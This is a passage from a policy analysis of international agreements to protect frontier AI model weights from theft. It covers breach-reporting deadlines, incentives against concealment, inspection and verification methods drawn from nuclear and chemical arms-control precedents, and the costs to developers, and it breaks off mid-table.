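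A breach can also go unnoticed for weeks. The 2026 incident involving the portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, was not a theft of weights, but it shows this delay. The access took place in June, OpenAI knew of it in August, and the government was told on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI knew. A three-day or five-day reporting limit would have run out by then, as would a 15-day limit unless OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August. But at least a month passed before OpenAI knew of the access, and no deadline that starts with knowledge would have shortened that.

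An agreement also has to specify whose knowledge of a breach starts the reporting period. If the period starts only when the board knows, managers can delay the report by not telling the board. It could start instead when any custodian or member of the security team has evidence of the breach. A cloud company's reporting period should start separately from the developer's, so that neither can wait for the other.

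Reporting between states involves two deadlines, one for the holder to tell its government and another for the government to tell the other parties. If the first were 72 hours and the second 48, the other parties would hear of a breach within five days. But a government could classify the holder's report and let the second deadline pass. New York has dealt with a similar problem on a small scale by requiring developers that choose to comply through an approved federal reporting standard to send the state a copy of each report when they send it to the federal authorities. Holders could likewise report to their government and the verification body at the same time, though few governments would want an international body to hear of a theft as soon as their own intelligence service does.

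### What the report contains and who keeps it confidential

The American state laws require a report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident and a short, plain description, though the forms in California and New York also cover whether the developer was using the model internally. This is reasonable for a first report on a tight deadline, since the developer may know little more.

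The EU code requires more information, but in stages. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, and the developer's response and recommendations. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. Developers may record that they do not yet know something, which removes one excuse for reporting late. They must keep the records for at least five years. According to the code, evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time anyone notices an incident, so developers have to collect it beforehand.

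For weights, the first report should let the recipient recognise the stolen file and judge how dangerous it is. It could give the model's identifier and hash from the declaration, the copy involved, the probable date of access, and whether the thief also has the decryption key, since losing an encrypted drive without its key is minor. The report should also say whether the stolen file is a version that refuses dangerous requests or an earlier checkpoint that doesn't, because the thief could use the earlier checkpoint immediately.

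All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests but let officials pass them to other parts of government. California's officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before doing so, while New York's may consider them. A company that reports to one office therefore cannot know how many others will read the report. An agreement could name the few people at the verification body who may open a report and require the body to log each reading. It could also limit the body to publishing anonymised yearly totals, as the states plan to do.

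### When the recipient is a rival state

When a company reports a theft to its own regulator, both usually want the thief caught, but a report to a rival state reveals up to three secrets.

A breach report can reveal three secrets to a rival. The first is a weakness in the victim's security. If the thief used an unpatched flaw in a network device, and the victim has the same device at four other sites, a full report would tell the rival how to get into all of them. The second is that a third party now has a model the rival could not obtain legally. The rival's intelligence service may try to buy or steal that copy instead of reporting it. The third is how the victim found out. The evidence may have come from an agent inside the foreign group or from a tapped connection, and a detailed report could expose either.

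The party receiving a breach report may be the one that stole the weights. In a treaty between the United States and China, each would suspect the other first after any skilled operation. If the suspicion were correct, the thief would learn from the report how much the victim had discovered and when to hide the evidence. But if the treaty allowed a party to withhold reports from a suspected culprit, the exception would apply to almost every serious case.

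The closest treaty precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms had gone off at a Swedish power station. States adopted the convention that September, and it entered into force in October.

Article 1 applies the duty to any accident that causes or may cause a radioactive release across a border that could matter for another state's safety. Article 2 requires the state to notify the IAEA "forthwith" and, directly or through the agency, the states that may be affected. The state must give the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location, then promptly supply information that helps others limit the consequences. Contact points must be available around the clock. A state may provide information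 in confidence, which restricts how other states may use it.

Three features of the convention would carry over well. The duty begins when a release is likely, before anyone has been hurt, which is the reverse of the American state laws. The notifying state can inform a rival through a neutral agency instead of directly. And the information it must give is based on what others need to protect themselves. The convention does require the accident's assumed or established cause, but only so far as it is relevant to the release across borders. A treaty on weights could be more careful and leave the cause out of the first notice.

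The convention is a weaker precedent on military secrets and enforcement. It does not oblige states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although Article 3 lets them do so voluntarily. It sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to report. States could also accept it more easily because other countries can detect radioactive fallout, as Sweden did, so a government that hides a reactor accident can expect its neighbours to find out within days. Other countries have no comparable way to detect the theft of a file.

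These limits are a reason to divide the report in two. Within five days of the holder's discovery, the party that lost the weights would notify the others through the verification body, giving only the model's identity and hash, the approximate date of loss, and whether the file was usable. It would keep the evidence of how it found out. It would report the method of attack once it had fixed the flaw or after a fixed period such as 90 days, whichever came first. If the other parties use the same flawed equipment, this delay would leave them exposed, so the party could warn them to replace it without explaining how the attack worked. A government that wanted to exploit the flaw itself would be reluctant to send even that warning.

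### What silence has to cost

Suppose that disclosing a breach costs the holder 100, in any unit. This includes investigations, embarrassment and lost business. If it conceals the breach and nobody finds out, it pays nothing. If someone does find out, it pays the same 100 plus an added penalty for hiding it:

average cost of concealment = chance of discovery × (100 + added penalty)

If disclosing a breach costs the holder 100 and one concealed breach in four is discovered, concealment costs 25 on average when there is no added penalty. A holder that considers only costs will therefore conceal the breach. The added penalty must exceed 300 to make disclosure cheaper, because at 300 concealment also costs 100 on average: 0.25 × (100 + 300) = 100.

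A safe harbour promises lighter treatment to a holder that reports on time. It can spare the holder only consequences that the parties control, such as fines or publication of its name, and it can't bring back customers who leave. Suppose it lowers the cost of disclosure from 100 to 60, but a holder caught concealing a breach still pays the full 100 plus the penalty.

| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed without safe harbour | Penalty needed with safe harbour |
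|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 500 |
| 25% | 300 | 140 |
| 50% | 100 | 20 |
| 75% | 33 | None |

At a 25% chance of discovery, the safe harbour cuts the necessary penalty by more than half. Doubling the chance of discovery cuts it slightly more, and with both, a small penalty is enough. This matters for an agreement between states, which will find it hard to impose large penalties on each other.

The existing American fines are far too small by this measure. At the same one-in-four odds, a $1 million penalty makes concealment more expensive than disclosure only if disclosure would cost the company less than about $333,000, and a $3 million penalty only if it would cost less than $1 million. The Heron-2 developer spent roughly $83 million on chips alone. Under the AI Act's much higher maximum, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, enough to make concealment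 more expensive for disclosure costs of up to €100 million.

No court could fine a government for hiding a theft, so the penalty would have to be the loss of something the agreement provides. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The regimes it outlines for AI use corrective plans, suspension or withdrawal of authorisation, and public disclosure of noncompliance, and the strictest adds graduated penalties. Under conditional limits, suspending a developer's permission to train would hurt it far more than any state fine. Under a halt, there would be no such permission to suspend, so the parties would need another penalty, such as more intrusive inspections or a lower cap on running copies. If the only penalty were ending the agreement, the other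 parties might overlook a concealed breach to keep the limits on training.

The chance of discovery also depends on how long the holder remains liable. If a secret has a 10% chance of coming out each year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the penalty needed without a safe harbour falls from 900 to about 144. The penalty for concealment should therefore never expire. Secrets can come out through employees or outside auditors. California protects certain employees who report violations of its law, but late amendments removed contractors from that protection, according to the committee's analysis. An agreement should protect contractors too, since they often work in data centres and may be the first to notice a missing drive.

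This reasoning assumes that the holder carefully weighs the consequences of hiding a breach, but the executive who decides to hide it may expect to have left the company before anyone finds out. The agreement could require a named officer, such as the custodian in the declaration, to sign a statement every quarter that he or she knows of no unreported breach, so that keeping one secret would require a personal lie.

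### Why a strict duty can discourage looking

A holder can only be punished for concealing a breach it knows about, so a heavy penalty for concealment gives it a reason to avoid finding out. Suppose the chance of a breach in a given year is 10%. Good monitoring costs 2 a year and would detect any breach, which the holder would then report at a cost of 100. Without monitoring, one breach in four still becomes known, also at a cost of 100, but the holder pays no concealment penalty because it concealed nothing.

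with monitoring: 2 + 0.10 × 100 = 12

without monitoring: 0.10 × 0.25 × 100 = 2.5

The holder saves 9.5 a year by not monitoring for breaches, and it never has to lie. Raising the penalty for concealment to 3,000 would not change that saving. Monitoring may help the holder detect an intruder early enough to stop the theft, but in this example it would have to save the holder 95 per breach to be worth paying for.

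A safe harbour helps here too, but not enough by itself. Even if it reduced the cost of disclosure to 20, monitoring would cost 2 + 0.10 × 20 = 4, which is still more than the 2.5 expected without monitoring. The parties also have to raise the cost of not monitoring. The security standard can require specific logs and alarms, and the agreement can penalise a holder when a breach comes to light that those logs would have shown. If that penalty added 100, the cost without monitoring would rise to 0.10 × 0.25 × 200 = 5, which is more than the 4 for monitoring. The reporting period could also start when a holder with the required monitoring would have known of the breach, so that switching off an alarm would not delay the deadline.

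The safe harbour needs conditions. The EU code has a mild version, in which signatories recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but this does not guarantee a lower fine. A stronger version could waive penalties for the breach itself if the holder reported on time, kept the required logs and helped the investigation. It should not waive the duty to fix the weakness, or a careless holder could report repeated thefts without improving its security.

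The hardest case is a holder whose weights were stolen because it ignored the security standard. If the safe harbour covers it, the other parties will feel they are rewarding negligence. But if the safe harbour excludes it, the holders with the worst security, and therefore perhaps the most breaches, will have the strongest reason to hide them. The best compromise is probably to penalise the holder for the missing safeguards, but much less than if someone else had discovered the theft.

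## Checking compliance without exposing the weights

A penalty for hiding a breach deters a holder only if someone else might discover the breach. The custody rules and the security standard also need outside checks, because a rival will not take the holder's word that it follows them. Checks range from a signed questionnaire to foreign inspectors who live beside the data centre. Many of the most conclusive checks also show the inspector how to steal the weights.

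### Six methods, from questionnaires to resident inspectors

In a self-assessment, the holder compares its own defences with the standard and signs the result. The verification body, which the parties empower to check compliance, learns only what the holder chooses to report, though it can later use a false statement against the holder. The American record with this method is discouraging. Mitch and colleagues report that the federal health department relied mainly on self-assessments in the early years of HIPAA, the law that protects medical records, and found widespread noncompliance once it began to audit. The Defense Department let contractors assess their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors that lacked even multifactor login, and the department now requires many contractors to hire outside assessors.

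A third-party auditor reads the holder's records, interviews staff and checks that the controls exist. This catches false claims and honest mistakes, but its reliability depends on the auditor's tools. In the payment card industry, some of the scanners used to certify companies missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The auditor learns a great deal about the defences but can limit its report to a pass or fail. A holder can tolerate this exposure if the auditor comes from its own country, but that shared nationality would make a rival government doubt the certificate.

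Penetration testers try to break in. They prove that a defence failed if they succeed, but little if they don't, for the reasons given with the security standard. They also learn which routes work, which is the most dangerous knowledge of all. In the strictest arrangement that Mitch and colleagues outline for AI, teams from the National Security Agency or CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would attack the company and report to an American regulator. Rival states, each testing its own companies, could tell each other when they ran the tests, how many serious weaknesses they found, and whether the holder had fixed them.

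Remote attestation, the same chip-signed proof that releases keys under the custody rules, doesn't require anyone to visit the site. The verification body learns roughly how many chips are enrolled and which approved program each one runs, which is much less than a penetration tester learns. But attestation does not cover chips outside the scheme or weights stored on a disconnected drive, and a state may be able to forge the proof. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort, partly by installing purpose-built verification hardware. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that militaries will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover that work.

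On-site inspectors can hash stored files, trace cables and question custodians, but they see the building only on the day they visit. The MIRI draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared chip cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. That is fast enough for chips, since nobody can empty a large data centre overnight, but a holder could copy a hidden model to a drive and wipe the original in under an hour.

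Continuous monitoring closes the gap between visits. The IAEA already does much of this with equipment, and Scher and colleagues cite its figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of designated missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh the larger vehicles that left, and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the plant. Watching the gate worked because a missile could only leave on a large vehicle. At a weight enclave, resident inspectors would also have to search people for drives and monitor the outbound cable. Their presence would create a security risk too, because within a few weeks they would know when the guards change shift.

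### Why proof of security can help a thief

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this problem has prevented many arms agreements. In its model, one state might secretly arm and another wants to monitor it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter the first state from cheating, but not so much that the second state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the first state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

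Their condition for deterring secret cheating, without the discount for future payoffs, is

[s + d × (1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − c

Here s is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds in a given period, d is the chance that monitoring detects the attempt, R is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, G is the gain from successful cheating, and c is the cost of cheating. In an invented example where s is 10%, R is 20, G is 100 and c is 2, monitoring has to detect at least a third of attempts. If G doubles to 200, it has to detect 89%. The formula assumes that success becomes known at once, because a newly armed state wants to use its new strength in bargaining. A state with a hidden AI model might prefer to use it quietly, and monitoring would then have to be even better.

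In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could allow full access at no risk. Deals fail because inspectors would also see other things.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods, including the years between the world wars and Iraq in the 1990s. Between the wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, who the British Admiralty feared would discover how far its stocks of war material had dwindled, and no such agreement followed. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid his weapons programmes and protected him.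 The United States was helping his domestic opponents at the time, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters.

The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can avoid the problem. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that their own government could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. They settled for access to one production plant and a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

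Other scholars blame domestic politics for most failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks object because the monitoring on offer is too weak to catch cheating, and that it is weak because stronger monitoring would be unsafe. Their cases show convincingly that governments worried that inspectors would spy, but it is harder to show that this worry, rather than one of many others, decided each negotiation.

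The trade-off is worst for things that are small, quick to make and easily mistaken for civilian goods, and for sites that hold other secrets. A weight file fits on a drive, is quick to copy and looks like any other large file. The secrets are also harder to separate from what the inspector came to check. Inspectors can count missiles without learning how to steal one, but to check a security standard for weights they have to study how the weights are protected.

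### Nuclear inspectors count the plutonium but do not test the guards

Nuclear governance deals with this by dividing the work between international inspectors and states. The inspectors carry out safeguards, which account for declared material. States are largely responsible for physical protection, meaning the guards, fences and alarms that keep thieves out.

The main treaty on physical protection is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. The original text, from 1980, mostly concerned international transport. An amendment in force since 2016 extends the duty to protect to facilities and to material in domestic use and storage, but makes each state entirely responsible for its own system. The IAEA publishes recommendations and since 1995 has offered a voluntary peer review called the International Physical Protection Advisory Service. A state invites a team of foreign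 experts, who compare its laws and facilities with international guidance and write a confidential report. The state decides which facilities they see and whether to take their advice.

This division makes sense for plutonium. Inspectors learn how much material a plant has, which is of limited use to a thief, and outsiders examine the plant's security only when invited. If the guards fail to prevent a theft, the next inspection should at least reveal that material is missing.

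Copying the nuclear division between accounting and protection would leave the protection of model weights unchecked, because nuclear states keep that half to themselves. Protection is the more important half for weights. Counting copies does not reveal a theft, so the parties would have to rely almost entirely on protection. Peer review would still help states that want better security, and allies could review each other's laboratories, but a state with something to hide would not invite reviewers.

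### A rival's inspectors at Site A

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closer to what an agreement on weights needs, because foreign inspectors enter private plants that hold trade secrets. Under its confidentiality annex, inspectors may take away only the minimum information they need, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a special commission settles disputes over leaks.

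The convention also lets a state demand a challenge inspection when it suspects another of a breach. The host may then use "managed access", which allows it to cover equipment, log off computers, remove sensitive papers and let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the host refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance some other way. States can also reject individual inspectors in advance.

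Suppose Chinese inspectors visit Site A, where Heron-2's American developer keeps two stored copies. Managed access might work as follows.

| Term to check | Full proof | How it helps a thief | Less revealing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared copies | Inspectors hash both files with their own equipment | Shows which machines hold the weights | A device behind a screen displays only "match" or "no match" |
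| Two-person approval | Access logs with names and times | Identifies people to bribe or blackmail | Logs with code numbers, plus interviews with a few custodians chosen at random |
| Outbound bandwidth cap | Inspectors trace every cable and test the limiter | Shows which device to sabotage | A sealed meter shows only whether traffic stayed under the cap |
| Software updates | A list of every program and version | Can be matched against known flaws | The host shows the update records for a random sample of machines |
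| Alarms | Inspectors trigger one and watch | Reveals how quickly guards respond | The host shows a recording with the times removed |

Disclosures that reveal less also prove less. A developer could give one employee two code numbers and approve its own requests, so the inspectors would need to confirm that the codes belonged to different people. A recording without times may show guards who arrived an hour late. Limiting what the bandwidth meter reveals weakens the evidence least, because the inspector needs only a yes or no, much as the INF sensor reported only the type of missile. Someone still has to check that no other cable bypasses the meter.

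The developer will suspect that a Chinese device for hashing the files also copies the weights, and the inspectors will suspect that an American one always displays "match". One solution is for the inspectors to bring two identical devices. The developer picks one to take apart and examine, and the inspectors use the other, which then stays in the enclave permanently. This would make a hidden trick risky for both sides, but the developer's engineers could still miss a subtle flaw.

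Confidentiality rules work best against careless or greedy inspectors. They would do less against an intelligence service that had placed its own officer on the team, since a spy would sign a secrecy agreement and then break it. Coe and Vaynman list ways to ease the trade-off, including having a third party employ the inspectors and report only whether the host complied. They add that both sides would have to trust the third party to stay impartial and keep out spies. In Iraq, the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection body.

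Challenge inspections are largely unproven, because no state demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. Under the convention, the other states on its executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Under the MIRI draft, a challenge inspection needs approval from the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China and takes proactive decisions by consensus. On its face, that would allow either country to block an inspection of its own sites.

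### When the verification body asks for a copy

The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data away from a training site, but the same article requires the state to provide checkpoints whenever the technical body asks. The body could therefore request the same file that an inspector would violate the treaty by taking.

This is risky even though the body can ask for checkpoints only from the runs it monitors and the draft normally caps new models at 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could lawfully fine-tune an existing model such as Heron-2 with between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. It would have to report the run, and every checkpoint from that run would have Heron-2's abilities. Over a few years the technical body could collect every party's best models, and a single break-in would then yield all of them.

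The article also requires the body to share information about declared training runs with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want this to support each country's own verification and probably don't mean the weights, but a drafter should exclude the weights explicitly because the current text does not.

The body needs checkpoints to test what a model can do, but it can run the tests without taking the file away. Inspectors could bring their test questions to the enclave, check that the model's hash matches the declaration, and leave with the scores. The developer would then see the questions and might train its next model to pass them, so the body would need new ones each time. A mutually trusted data centre could also host the tests. In the version Harack and colleagues propose, software would hide each side's secrets from the other. If the body ever stores weights, the agreement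 should give it the same duties as any other holder, including meeting the required security level, declaring its copies and reporting breaches, and someone else would have to inspect it.

### Twenty sites out of two hundred

Suppose the parties declare 200 data centres and the inspectors have time to visit 20 a year, chosen at random. One of the 200 holds a hidden copy of Heron-2. If the inspectors always recognise the copy when they reach the right site, their chance of finding it in a year is

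20 ÷ 200 = 10%

If the copy stays where it is and the inspectors draw a new sample each year, the chance of finding it rises to about 41% over five years. The chance of finding at least one copy is also about 41% in the first year if the cheating party has hidden copies at five of the sites. Sampling is therefore reasonably good at catching large or long-lasting violations.

These figures are generous, because inspectors at the right site could still miss a hidden file that is encrypted or stored among thousands of drives. If they would find it only half the time, the yearly chance of finding it falls to 5%. If the holder learns the list of 20 sites a day early, it can move the copy to one of the other 180, and the chance drops to zero.

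Heron-2's one-terabyte file fits on a single drive, which the holder could keep in a bank vault, an embassy or a garage. None of these is among the 200 declared sites, so inspectors would not find the drive even if they visited every site daily. Spending more on inspections would therefore increase confidence only about the declared sites. The holder could even run the model without exposing the copy, because a compressed version fits on an unregistered server.

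### Who would do the checking and impose the penalties

Mitch and colleagues compared seven American regimes and concluded that a regime needs a capable institution, clear requirements, independent verification and some means of enforcement. Companies tended to leave more gaps in their security when one of these was weak.

The electricity industry's regime was weak at first because it lacked legal authority. Its standards body, NERC, ran a voluntary scheme that some companies did not fully follow, and it lobbied for power to penalise them, which Congress granted in 2005. The chemical industry's regime lost its legal basis in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce the rules. The health department had authority but too few staff. It oversees more than a million organisations, and between 2010 and 2023 its investigative staff shrank by 30%, at one point to 60 investigators, while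 complaints and breaches increased.

An agreement on weights would cover far fewer organisations, so a small expert staff could know each of them well. Funding may be a bigger worry, because in the MIRI draft the members of the Executive Council pay for the verification body, and either the United States or China could cripple it by withholding its contribution.

Mitch and colleagues outline four arrangements for AI developers and rate them using their own judgment. The arrangements differ mainly in what a company stands to lose.

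| Arrangement | Who runs it | What a company risks | Security achieved | Likely compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A regulator in the Commerce Department, under a new law | Fines, suspended training or deployment | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies | Government business | Medium | Medium |
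| Industry certification | A consortium of developers | Its certificate and reputation | Medium-low | Medium-low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Companies, with government help | Nothing beyond ordinary market pressure | Low | Low |

The mandatory arrangement starts with a plan to correct the problem, typically within 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. If the company doesn't comply, fines for the worst failures begin at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million for each further day. Mitch and colleagues also suggest a ceiling on total fines, such as 2% of annual revenue. A company with $5 billion in revenue would reach that ceiling of $100 million after 18 days. Its fines would then stop growing, and the pressure to comply would come from the power to suspend training.

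In the regimes Mitch and colleagues studied, officials rarely used their harshest penalties. They usually gave a company time to fix the problem and helped it do so, which probably encourages companies to be frank. Mitch and colleagues could not say which regime produces the best security, because little public data exists on how well the regulated companies resist attacks. All of their cases are also American, and each of the government regimes could rely on courts and public contracts.

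No international body has that kind of power over Washington or Beijing. It is more practical for each state to set mandatory standards at home and for the international body to check that the national regulator exists, has staff and carries out its inspections. This is less intrusive than checking the companies directly, but it fails when the government itself is hiding a copy of the weights. An accord among companies would resemble the consortium, and Mitch and colleagues doubt that a consortium could enforce much without some authority from government.

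### What inspectors can confirm and what they cannot

| Term | What inspectors can confirm | What depends on intelligence or insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Declared copies | Number, place and hash at the listed sites | Copies anywhere else |
| Deletion | Destruction of the listed drives and keys | A copy made beforehand |
| Two-person approval | That the system requires it and custodians use it | Whether both custodians work for a spy service |
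| Outbound bandwidth cap | Traffic on the known cables | A hidden cable, or a drive carried out by hand |
| Security level | That the fixed controls are in place | Whether they would stop the best attackers |
| Breach reports | That the required logs exist | Whether the holder noticed a theft and kept quiet |

Satellites and intercepted messages helped to verify missile treaties, but Harack and colleagues think such unilateral methods are of limited use for computation, because they rarely reveal what a computer is doing. Insiders are therefore the best source of information about hidden copies. Iraq concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 war, and the outside world found out only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

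An agreement can make it easier for insiders to report violations, though it can't ensure that they will. In the mandatory arrangement described by Mitch and colleagues, employees could report violations confidentially to the regulator, which could then inspect, and retaliation would be illegal. This would work fairly well when a company hides something from its own government, but an engineer who told an international body about a secret copy at a defence ministry could go to prison for espionage. The MIRI draft calls for protected reporting channels while states gather their chips into declared sites. A treaty on weights could extend those channels to hidden copies and forbid states to prosecute people who use them. Governments would most strongly resist promising not to prosecute people who report military copies, although that is where the protection would matter most.

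The same lack of evidence can hurt an honest party. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that they continued. The agencies had little direct evidence and attributed this to Iraq's known skill at concealment. A state accused of keeping a secret copy of a model would be in the same position, since no number of clean inspections could prove that the copy didn't exist. The parties should therefore agree in advance what evidence justifies an accusation, such as a matching file or a named witness, and how the accused can answer it.

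## What the terms cost developers

Inspectors, custodians and isolated buildings cost a developer money every day, even if nobody ever tries to steal its weights. These expenses are easier to calculate than the losses from slower research, customers the developer has to turn away, or a model it can no longer publish, but those losses are probably larger and would cause most of the resistance.

### Buildings, chips and staff

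IFP estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would need "tens of billions" in funding. The essay doesn't give the number of data centres this would cover, or the share that would go on the chips and power any site of the same size needs. It also has no estimate for SL3 or SL4, which developers would have to reach first. Under its plan the government would own the buildings, so taxpayers would presumably pay for a large part of them.

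The biggest developers already sign contracts on that scale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power under terms that run into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. An SL5 programme costing $30 billion, a round number within IFP's range, would equal about ten months of payments at that full monthly rate.

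Thiergart and colleagues would require developers to rebuild offices as well as data centres. Staff could log in to the isolated company network only from rooms that meet an adapted version of the American intelligence agencies' standard for secret material, with radio shielding and entrances that stop one person from following another in. Developers would also have to inspect components for counterfeits and tampering, keep lists of approved manufacturers, and hold subcontractors to the same requirements. These checks would delay a company that now installs chips as fast as it can get them.

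Guarding the weights is cheap by comparison. Keeping two authorised people in a secure area around the clock takes 336 person-hours a week, or about ten full-time staff after allowing for holidays and illness. At an assumed $400,000 each, they would cost $4 million a year per site. Vetting may burden developers more through lost recruits than through salaries, since some researchers will refuse the interviews and the restrictions on their next job. IFP thinks proper screening may also need exceptions to employment law, and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

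Mitch and colleagues rate how heavily each of their four arrangements for AI security would burden industry, but they don't estimate the costs in dollars. Government-enforced standards would impose the heaviest burden and voluntary cooperation none. The arrangements they rate as more secure are generally more burdensome. They also warn that overly strict requirements could shut out small firms, because many security costs are the same whatever the size of the company. A fixed cost of $50 million a year would take half the revenue of a firm that earns $100 million. It would take about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue if the company kept up its pace from the first half of 2026, when it reported $16.3 billion.

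### Slower research

The signed-code rule for enclaves slows the work that needs the covered weights and leaves the rest alone. Suppose that a quarter of a laboratory's research needs those weights, and that waiting for tests and signatures makes that quarter take 50% longer:

relative pace = 1 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 1.5) ≈ 0.89

The laboratory as a whole would work about 11% more slowly. Both inputs to this estimate are invented, and the result depends heavily on the first. The rule would barely slow a laboratory that tests most of its ideas on small models, but it would constantly slow one that studies the inner workings of its best model. A developer could measure the actual slowdown by putting one team under the rule for a few months, and negotiators would do well to ask for such a trial before they settle the wording.

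The developer has to cut down its code before anyone can test it. The SL5 draft allows only the minimum necessary software inside an enclave, and IFP says leading laboratories' codebases can run to billions of lines. The draft also requires both automated screening and human review of all data from outside. A person reading 400 tokens a minute would need about 21,000 working years to read a trillion tokens, so reviewers could only sample a training set or check what the automated screening had flagged. An agreement that copied the requirement without specifying one of these methods would stop training.

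The single-building rule would slow the largest training runs. A developer with three equal sites could use only a third of its chips for any one covered run, so a run that would have taken 100 days would take about 300. The other two sites could serve customers or run smaller experiments in the meantime. The developer could also build one much larger site, but that takes years. Under a halt, the rule would add no delay, because nobody would be allowed to start such a run anyway.

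### Customers the developer could no longer serve

Lost sales could easily exceed all of these costs. Suppose a public service sends out a million tokens a second at an average price of $10 per million, earning about $315 million a year. A bandwidth cap strict enough to make stealing the weights take a year would let through 8,000 tokens a second, which would earn about $2.5 million a year. Compressing the text would recover some of the lost income, but the developer would still lose most of its income from the model.

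Its costs would not fall to match. Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much its customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, a summary of the company's IPO prospectus. That would matter less to the laboratory Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, which uses its best model mainly for its own research, but in 2026 revenue from customers still pays for the chips.

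A developer also sells through companies that host its models. When Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5 in July, it planned to make the model available again on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own platform. If an agreement required every host to meet the same security level, the developer would lose sales through any host that fell short. Some hosts may be slow to meet it, since the major cloud providers have models that compete with Anthropic's. Few banks or hospitals could build the enclave they would need to keep the weights on their own machines.

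Even a record-keeping rule can deter customers. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, a change it says "carries real costs for us with customers". *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the model's data-retention problems among several reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026.

### Illustration 1: what preventing a theft is worth

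Suppose a stolen model would cost its developer $10 billion, and the security measures cut the chance of theft from 15% a year to 5%:

yearly benefit = $10 billion × 0.10 = $1 billion

A developer that considers just its own finances would pay for these measures only if they cost less than $1 billion a year. For Anthropic, $1 billion would be about 3% of annual revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026.

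The $10 billion loss figure could be far too high. A spy service that steals a model for its own use doesn't sell it to others, so the developer may not lose any customers. If the loss were only $1 billion, the same measures would be worth $100 million a year.

Stealing a model also harms people other than its developer. Suppose the thief does $40 billion of damage to hospitals, banks and other victims of cyberattacks, in addition to the developer's $10 billion loss. Preventing the theft is then worth $5 billion a year in total, but only $1 billion of that goes to the developer. If the measures cost $2 billion a year, the developer refuses them and everyone together is $3 billion a year worse off. IFP gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in wartime, which would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime. The theft could also bring down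 the agreement itself, a loss that no developer includes in its accounts.

### Illustration 2: how a slowdown uses up a lead

Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival. The security measures slow its research by 10%, while the rival keeps its pace. The developer loses a tenth of a month every month:

months until the lead is gone = 4 ÷ 0.10 = 40

At a 25% slowdown, the lead would last 16 months. Both figures assume steady progress. If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, falling behind would slow a laboratory further, and the lead would disappear sooner.

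If both developers slow down by 10%, the leader keeps its lead, which even grows slightly in calendar time because the rival now needs about 4.4 months to do four months' work. A developer outside the agreement would gain on both, but one that started a year behind would need ten years to catch up. The agreement can therefore leave out weak developers for a while, but not one that is a month behind the leader.

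### Why a developer may refuse alone what it would accept with others

A developer slowed by 10% loses 1.2 months of lead a year. If the measures are worth $1 billion a year to it, as in the first illustration, it should refuse to adopt them unilaterally whenever it values a month of lead at more than about $830 million, even if the measures are free.

Suppose instead that a month's lead is worth $1.5 billion, that any loss to one developer is an equal gain to its rival, and that the measures cost each of them $300 million a year. Each developer's yearly result, in billions of dollars, depends on what both companies do.

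| | Rival adopts the measures | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts the measures | +0.7 | −1.1 |
| Developer does not | +1.8 | 0 |

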